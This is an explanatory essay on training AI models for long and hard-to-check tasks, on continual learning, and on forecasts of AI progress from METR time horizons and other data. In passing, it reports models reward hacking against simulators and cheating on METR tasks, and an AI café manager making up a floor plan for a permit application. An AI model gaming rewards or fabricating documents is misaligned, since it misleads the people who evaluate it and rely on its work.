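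Lambert's main evidence was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, using millions of tokens per request. OpenAI's launch post said the model was trained on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, with the methods behind o1. Lambert took this to mean that the model had practiced the parts of the job, such as finding a fact or running a calculation. He thought that prompts and extra running time then let it combine these parts into a long investigation, and that it was never rewarded for the finished report.

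OpenAI's description is so brief that it could also fit training on whole reports. But Lambert's reading plausibly explains how products could handle long tasks before anyone trained on them. Since gains in reliability compound over many steps, a developer can improve day-long behavior by training on eight-minute tasks, at $48 a group instead of $9,600. This works only as long as the model's sole weakness is in the individual steps. An agent that picks the wrong plan in the first hour, or forgets by the tenth hour why it rejected an option, fails in a way that no short task would reveal.

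### Training on whole attempts in 2026

A year later, developers had begun to train on such behavior directly. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.ai used to train its GLM-5.2 model on attempts that outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In a process called context compaction, the model summarizes the goal, the work so far, unsolved errors and likely next steps when the window is nearly full. It then continues from the summary and the last two exchanges with its environment.

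Products already did this, but usually without training the model to write good summaries. If a summary leaves out one file path or error message, that can ruin the rest of an attempt. Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash do the same programming tasks with summaries from three different models. It solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of the tasks, depending only on which model wrote the summaries.

*CompactionRL* uses a single reward at the end to train both the work and the summaries. It drops GRPO's groups because every attempt in a group has to wait for the slowest, and compaction makes the lengths vary even more. Instead, it makes one attempt per prompt and brings back the critic, the extra network that GRPO had removed. The critic estimates at each point how well the attempt is likely to turn out. If its estimate drops after the model misreads the date format, training penalizes the tokens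 with that mistake more than the good work before them.

Compaction also makes it harder to assign credit. The software trains the model on each stretch between summaries separately, and a simple version would apply the final reward at the end of every stretch. An early summary would then get as much credit as the last command. Li's team gives less credit the more tokens the model still had to write before the attempt ended.

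The team compared the trained models with the same base models, which also used compaction during the tests. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model and test | Base model | After CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 20.2 |

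These results are evidence against the claim in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that critics do poorly with language models. They also show that a reward at the end can improve decisions made several summaries earlier. But the attempts were short by Lambert's standard. The windows held 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, and the model could compact at most three times, so an attempt could use at most about 320,000 tokens. In the experiment with different summarizers, the average attempt needed only one summary.

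Other researchers doubt that a reward at the end is enough. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the effect of one summary depends on everything the model does afterwards, including later summaries, so it adds a separate signal that evaluates each summary directly. Li's team had decided against such a signal because a hand-made measure of a good summary may miss details that the model later needs.

*SRPO* (2026) tries to get more feedback from each attempt. The model reflects on what it did, and a copy that can see the reflection teaches the original, giving it a signal for every token. The paper claims that methods of this kind match sparse-reward training with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. However, the quality of the extra signal depends on the quality of the reflection. If the model blames the new database when the real fault was the date format, it gets a misleading signal across ten million tokens.

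A person who reviews the attempt could write better advice. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that research agents run for 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed logs, which the evaluator studies and then reduces to one number. Since the evaluator has already worked out what went wrong, writing it down takes little extra effort. Written advice seems most worthwhile for long tasks, where an hour of an expert's time may cost less than another attempt.

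So far, Lambert's slight pessimism looks about right. Models now complete much longer tasks than they did in mid-2025, by METR's measurements, and at least one large model has trained with rewards that apply across several context windows. But the published experiments reach only a few hundred thousand tokens, and the tasks he had in mind start at a million. The leading American companies may well have gone further in private, but their models' success at long tasks doesn't prove it, because training on parts of those tasks, combined with good summaries, could produce much of the same improvement.

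### When each trial takes a day in the laboratory

A company can shorten the wait in software tasks by buying faster processors, but these don't make a cell culture grow faster. Kourabi and Patel report that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days.

R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. If each attempt had required a $500 experiment, the experiments would have cost $2.7 billion, and if the results for each step had taken a day to arrive, the training would have taken 28 years.

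Companies are therefore trying to learn more from each experiment. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build an AI scientist, has its models test ideas in a series of increasingly realistic simulators, and runs physical experiments only on the ideas that pass. It is also building a large laboratory. Published results often conflict even for comparable measurements, while a company that runs its own experiments knows exactly how each one was done. Medra, another start-up, plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and intends to supply data to companies that train models.

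With a simulator, attempts are cheap and a program can score them, as in the billing example. Reward hacking also returns. A model that trains against a simulator of new materials will find the materials that the simulator overrates, and researchers will have to identify these through expensive laboratory experiments, one at a time.

Developers can also divide the work into steps and score each step soon after it happens. Kourabi and Patel suggest doing this with rubrics, like those OpenAI uses in a test of scientific research skills. A rubric can be used to check that an experiment has a control group, but it is much less useful for judging whether the experiment was worth doing, for the same reasons that research judgment is hard to score in general.

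Some of the most successful AI systems in science avoided the problem by learning from existing results. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures in a public database. Researchers had spent decades producing those data, but the model could train on each structure as often as needed, and each contained far more information than a pass or a fail. That favors pretraining-style learning where a large, reliable record exists, and reinforcement learning for the smaller number of decisions that need new experiments.

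Kourabi and Patel still expect high-compute reinforcement learning for science to become valuable rather quickly, because many easy gains remain. They seem most likely to be right about narrow subjects with good simulators and fast measurements. They also say that laboratory automation is a decades-old problem and that progress tends to come from restricting its scope. A robot laboratory that works for one kind of material may therefore not help much with drug trials.

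An experienced chemist would need far fewer than 5.3 million experiments, because she learns from details such as the color of a failed mixture or a drifting reading, as well as from whether the reaction worked. Patel makes the same point about an entrepreneur, who learns much more from her last company than the one bit that it failed. The chemist can also use what she learned the day before, which a model with fixed weights can do only if notes from that day are in its context.

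### Learning after release

Continual learning would let a model change its weights as it works. In his interview with Amodei, Patel said his video editors spend months learning what his audience likes and which compromises he prefers. He said language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but without continual learning he has no way to coach them towards a nine.

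Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed consider learning after release essential, and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build models that can do it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. They argue that whatever a model learned before release is therefore a rough approximation, so it has to keep adjusting to the small part of the world where it operates.

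If they are right, adding environments can never be enough. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes. To train it in simulation, engineers first have to understand echolocation well enough to simulate it, then correct the simulator whenever the real drone behaves differently. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need either step. Sutton adds that an assistant needs to learn what a particular person is thinking, which nobody can simulate.

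Javed explains that the obvious method, updating the weights after every correction, fails because training the whole model on one new example damages much of what it already knew. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids it, as he understands their method, by collecting data from a great many users and making one update from the whole batch. This is a sort of continual learning that already exists in a commercial product, but it teaches the model what users have in common. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific, without 100,000 other people's preferences also shaping the update.

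Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a cure with two parts. First, each weight would have its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Second, the system would keep adding new units with random starting values, because a network loses its initial randomness during ordinary training and gradually becomes unable to learn new things. He and his colleagues published an algorithm for this second part, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*.

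Javed thinks a language model would have to train with these methods from the beginning, so that it learns how to learn along with everything else, and that developers couldn't add them to an existing model. That makes the proposal expensive to test, and in the interview neither man offered results from a large language model. They also have a company to promote. Their argument that the world is too big to learn in advance is strong, but it doesn't show that their algorithm solves the problem.

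Existing reinforcement learning methods may also be poorly suited to learning after release. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that nearly all of them assume a training period followed by a test, in a world that researchers can reset. GRPO is an extreme case because it compares several attempts at the same task, and an assistant that has sent a tactless email to a client can't go back and try seven other versions.

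Bowling and Elelimy propose judging a continual learner in hindsight, by how much better it would have done in each situation it actually met if it had followed some other fixed policy from then on. If this regret shrinks towards zero on average, the agent is adapting well. They concede that the measure can't show which of two agents is better, since each agent's choices lead it into different situations. A company would still need ordinary tests to find out whether its updates were helping.

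### Is a long context enough?

Amodei thinks that AI may not need any of this to transform the economy. He told Patel that models already have two substitutes for learning on the job. Broad training gives them more knowledge than any new employee has, and they can learn the rest from their context. A model that reads a whole code base before it starts work learns in minutes what might take an engineer six months. He said that unfamiliarity with the code base isn't one of the main complaints about Anthropic's coding models.

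He compared a million tokens of context to days or weeks of human learning, and considered lengthening it an engineering problem. As a hedge, Anthropic was also working on continual learning, which he saw a good chance of solving within a year or two. Lambert, however, had called such a breakthrough unpredictable.

Patel answered that code is a special case because the code base is a written record of most of what an engineer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. He also noted that context windows had grown little for about two years, and that people found models worse at using very long ones. Amodei said that quality drops when a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with long ones.

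If the video editor takes in 150 words a minute, six months of work (about 1,000 hours) comes to 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens. A million-token window would hold about two weeks of that. A model could work from a summary, since the editor doesn't remember every word either. But Li's results show how much depends on what a summary leaves out, even when it covers a single programming task.

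Notes should work well for lessons that people can put into words, such as "cut the discussion of sponsors" or "this client hates bullet points". Lambert argued that a memory of past conversations, which ChatGPT already had, could achieve much of this without changing the weights. Some skills are harder to write down. Javed mentions people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They relearn over two or three years by watching their feet, and no written instructions could teach them in an afternoon. It is unclear how much office work depends on skills that are this hard to write down, and the answer largely determines whether Amodei or Sutton is right about the economy.

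Lambert also doubted that continual learning was desirable. The nearest existing example is a social media feed such as TikTok, which learns a person's interests within minutes, and he didn't want a company to have that kind of feedback loop inside private conversations. He added that the large companies have little commercial reason to offer personal models, because serving a few models to many customers saves them money.

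Morris's experiment weakens the last point. If a useful change fits into 26 bytes, or even a few kilobytes, a company could store one for each customer and apply it to a shared model. The small size might also limit forgetting, and Morris's team cites evidence that reinforcement learning makes models forget less than imitation does. But their model learned from tens of thousands of attempts at problems with known answers, while Patel's editor gets a few remarks a week about videos that will each be edited only once.

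## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend measured on tasks a program can check. Whether that trend also holds for office work or scientific research depends on how far gains transfer and whether developers can train on work that is long or hard to check. Forecasters looking at the same charts therefore arrive at dates years apart.

### What the forecasts assume

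In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel two forecasts that depend on different assumptions. He expected models to do end-to-end coding within one or two years. He also gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of AI systems that each match top human experts.

The forecast for end-to-end coding depends little on skills transferring from checkable tasks to others, because programs can check most code. Amodei distinguished this forecast from his earlier prediction that models would write 90% of lines of code, which he said had come true at Anthropic but called "a very weak criterion". End-to-end coding also includes setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. Patel doubted that models limited to checkable work could automate even software engineering, because engineers also write about what to build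 and why. Amodei replied that grand strategy is the company's job, but agreed that engineers write design documents.

The ten-year forecast assumes much more transfer from checkable to uncheckable work. Amodei puts about a 5% chance on models still failing at uncheckable work in ten years, such as making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing method CRISPR. He puts another 5% on shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories.

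The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR released a new version of its time-horizon measurements. His forecast therefore assumes that success on METR's software tasks is strong evidence of how close AI is to replacing engineers. By November he expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

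Ord, by contrast, predicted in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that progress would slow appreciably from 2027. This fits his argument that reinforcement learning has used up its cheap tenfold increases in compute. The prediction depends on better methods not making up for the rising cost.

### Are better environments already in the trend?

In a September 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that he expected better reinforcement learning environments to sustain the trend in AI progress but not to accelerate it, because they had probably already driven much of the previous year's progress. He was responding to a popular argument that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, so progress would suddenly speed up once they got good ones.

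His reasoning applies to any promising advance. A steady trend is the sum of many improvements, and each looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Having no such improvements in sight would be a reason to expect a slowdown. He counted perhaps two advances in twenty years that broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining. At a rate of one per decade, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%.

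Greenblatt answered four objections:

- **Companies have only just started to improve their environments.** He replied that the money and staff would come from other projects that were nearly as productive. Environments would have to be a much better investment than those projects to speed up overall progress, and he saw no public evidence that they were.
- **Models will soon build their own environments.** He expected models to help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone, so the effect should arrive gradually.
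- **Companies are botching their largest training runs and will soon stop.** He thought they would always botch some, because each run is bigger than the last. Even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress. A company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed the problems.
- **OpenAI has made a secret advance in checking answers, which won it a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.** Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it. He conceded that such an advance could help with the parts of software work that are harder to check, such as writing code that is easy to understand.

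A year later, the reply about models building environments looks right so far. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs, but only 29% of those to create training and evaluation environments, according to a Russian summary of company figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on about 40 benchmarks, is a broader test. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin says the index has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as it did before. Scaling up reinforcement learning may therefore have accelerated the index's growth once. Since late 2024 the best score has grown by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth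 of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Spending on environments grew enormously over this period without an obvious second acceleration, as Greenblatt predicted.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in hours of human work. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task about six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This length indicates how hard the task is for people, and models usually finish much faster.

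METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is four doublings in fifteen months, or about one every four months. Epoch's index gives a similar pace. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 4.3 months.

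METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. The best models also succeed at most of the tasks, so there are few failures from which to estimate their limits. Even for the previous generation's Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours with a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5 to 61 hours.

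Reward hacking also makes time horizons harder to estimate, because the result depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheats. Suppose that, on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in four runs out of ten, cheats in two and fails in four. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR drops those runs. Since the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the estimate could be above, below or equal to the length of these tasks. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

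Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have inflated the growth in time horizons in 2024, when leading models were passing through that range. It can't explain the four doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

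### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from 16 hours is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would reach a month in about 14 months, or July 2027. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured over 2019 to 2025, it would take 24 months, until May 2028. Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation gave three years, or September 2028, so the measured trend has been faster than he projected.

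These dates apply only to tasks like METR's. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by a program, so they closely resemble the tasks in RLVR. The trend could continue even if models improved little at anything else. METR found similar growth in some other domains, though the horizons themselves were very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

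The human times also come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on their first day. An employee who knows the code might finish a 16-hour task much faster.

A 50% success rate can also mean that a model never solves some of the tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. More attempts would help with the tasks it sometimes solved but not the ones it never solved. A company that wanted to replace its engineers would need to know which tasks fall into each group.

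### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often agents completed real tasks on their own. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives a rough idea of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
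| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew quickly, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both horizons lie outside or near the edge of the range that the two success rates cover, so their exact values are unreliable. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

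Still, the calculation may explain why people read the company's data differently. In September, Naam concluded from earlier figures that OpenAI's 80% horizon had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In his November essay, he puts it at 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and gives 9 minutes for Google. He reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's headline, by contrast, was that success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled.

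Both can be true if agents have learned to finish more long tasks while still failing too many short ones. Unclear instructions or a misjudged priority can spoil a twenty-minute job as easily as a four-hour one. The improvement on long tasks is valuable to someone who can check the result and try again, but it changes little for someone who wants to stop checking.

Naam calculates that estimates of the 80% horizon based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 times OpenAI's measured figure. METR's use of people unfamiliar with the project might explain up to a tenfold difference, which leaves about a threefold gap. Slow adoption, which Amodei often cites as a reason AI's effects lag behind its abilities, can't easily explain the rest, because by October OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

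The starting point therefore changes the extrapolation a great deal. The table shows when models would reach 167 hours, counting from May 2026 for METR's tasks and October 2026 for OpenAI's. Naam gives the four-hour figure for Mythos Preview at 80% success.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (16 hours) | 3.4 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
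| METR's tasks, 80% success (4 hours) | 5.4 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success (2.2 hours) | 6.2 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success (16 minutes) | 9.3 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

The last row is optimistic. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it seems to have grown between March and October, it would take about 14 years to reach a month. Seven months of noisy data can't support a forecast that long, but they are a reason to doubt that the four-month pace applies to reliable work on real tasks.

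### Where judgment matters

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

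Wiblin describes a similar contrast in business. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, graders prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders are also AI models. But when Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, it hired baristas and arranged electricity but also made up a floor plan for a permit application and missed food orders. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the system ran the café badly.

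These results show that models are worse at messy work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly, which matters more for forecasts. If models are improving at messy work as fast as at other work, they are only a few doublings behind on it. No existing test can compare the two rates, which Wiblin considers one of the most important gaps in forecasting.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

A forecast can also be wrong because the pace of progress changes. If models speed up AI research, they may shorten every later doubling. After an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

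The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In July, Wiblin saw little sign of lasting acceleration. Mythos had jumped ahead of the trend, which he thought was due to a much larger base model, but its successor returned to the old pace. Scores then rose faster again with newer models, some unreleased. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

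METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. This is evidence against forecasts like Ord's, in which compute determines the pace of progress. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

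The study provides weaker evidence about work that can't be checked. METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). Researchers also told METR that models mostly assist them and make few contributions on their own. OpenAI staff similarly credited people with most of the key ideas behind recent models. A company can double its pace with this kind of help and still depend on people to decide what to try.

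### Three scenarios

The forecasts are easier to compare when grouped by three ways training could develop. The dates are rough inferences from the extrapolations above and assume that neither governments nor companies hold development back.

| Scenario | Benchmarks | Real work | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transfer | Models score well on unfamiliar kinds of test from the first day | Messy work improves about as fast as tidy work, from a lower starting point | 2027 or 2028 |
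| Weak transfer, cheap new domains | First scores on unfamiliar tests are low, then rise within months as developers build similar tasks | Models improve one field at a time, starting with the most profitable | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Weak transfer, with uncheckable or long tasks as the barrier | Models keep saturating tests that a program can score | Agents do more of each job, but people still choose the goals and judge the results | Most engineering by about 2028, full automation only after new methods arrive |

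If transfer is strong, METR's trend is a fair guide to research in general, so the first two rows of the extrapolation table apply. Amodei comes close to assuming this scenario in his 90% figure. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which also fits this scenario. ARC-AGI-3 scores could be an early sign of strong transfer, but developers may have trained their models on similar games.

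If transfer is weak but training environments for new domains are cheap to build, AI research should still be automated early. It is largely software work, and AI companies have both the money and the motive to build tasks from their own researchers' work. Accountancy or logistics might follow later, when somebody pays for the environments, so a forecaster who took automated AI research as a sign that all office work was about to change would expect that change too soon. The dates in the table come from the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks.

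If uncheckable or long tasks are the barrier, benchmarks are a poor guide to timing. Amodei's coding forecast could come true on schedule even if his larger one fails. Forecasters can't use a trend line to predict when the missing methods will arrive, whether those are better graders, ways to train on week-long attempts, or continual learning. Greenblatt's rate of one trend-breaking advance per decade implies a 50% chance of one within about seven years, but that advance might not be one of the missing methods.

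Automating AI research might not remove the barrier, either. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most of them. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where no examples exist, and an automated researcher couldn't build a good simulation of work it doesn't yet understand. The strongest reply is that automated researchers might find ways for models to learn on the job, which would produce the missing data. But finding those ways takes research judgment, which was weak in METR's newest tests.

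The evidence from late 2026 fits weak transfer somewhat better than strong transfer, because models still do poorly at judgment after two years of rapid gains on checkable tasks. It doesn't yet distinguish between the two weak-transfer scenarios. METR could learn more by giving the same open-ended assignments to each new generation of models. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful this year. If they found a third of the new ones useful next year, judgment would be improving quickly, whether through transfer or through training aimed at judgment.

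Forecasters may disagree about dates largely because they give each scenario a different probability. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is 80% if transfer is strong, 40% if new domains are easy to add, and 10% if uncheckable or long tasks are the barrier. One gives the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and gets an overall chance of 54%. The other gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, and gets 33%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sounds closer to the first. He puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028.
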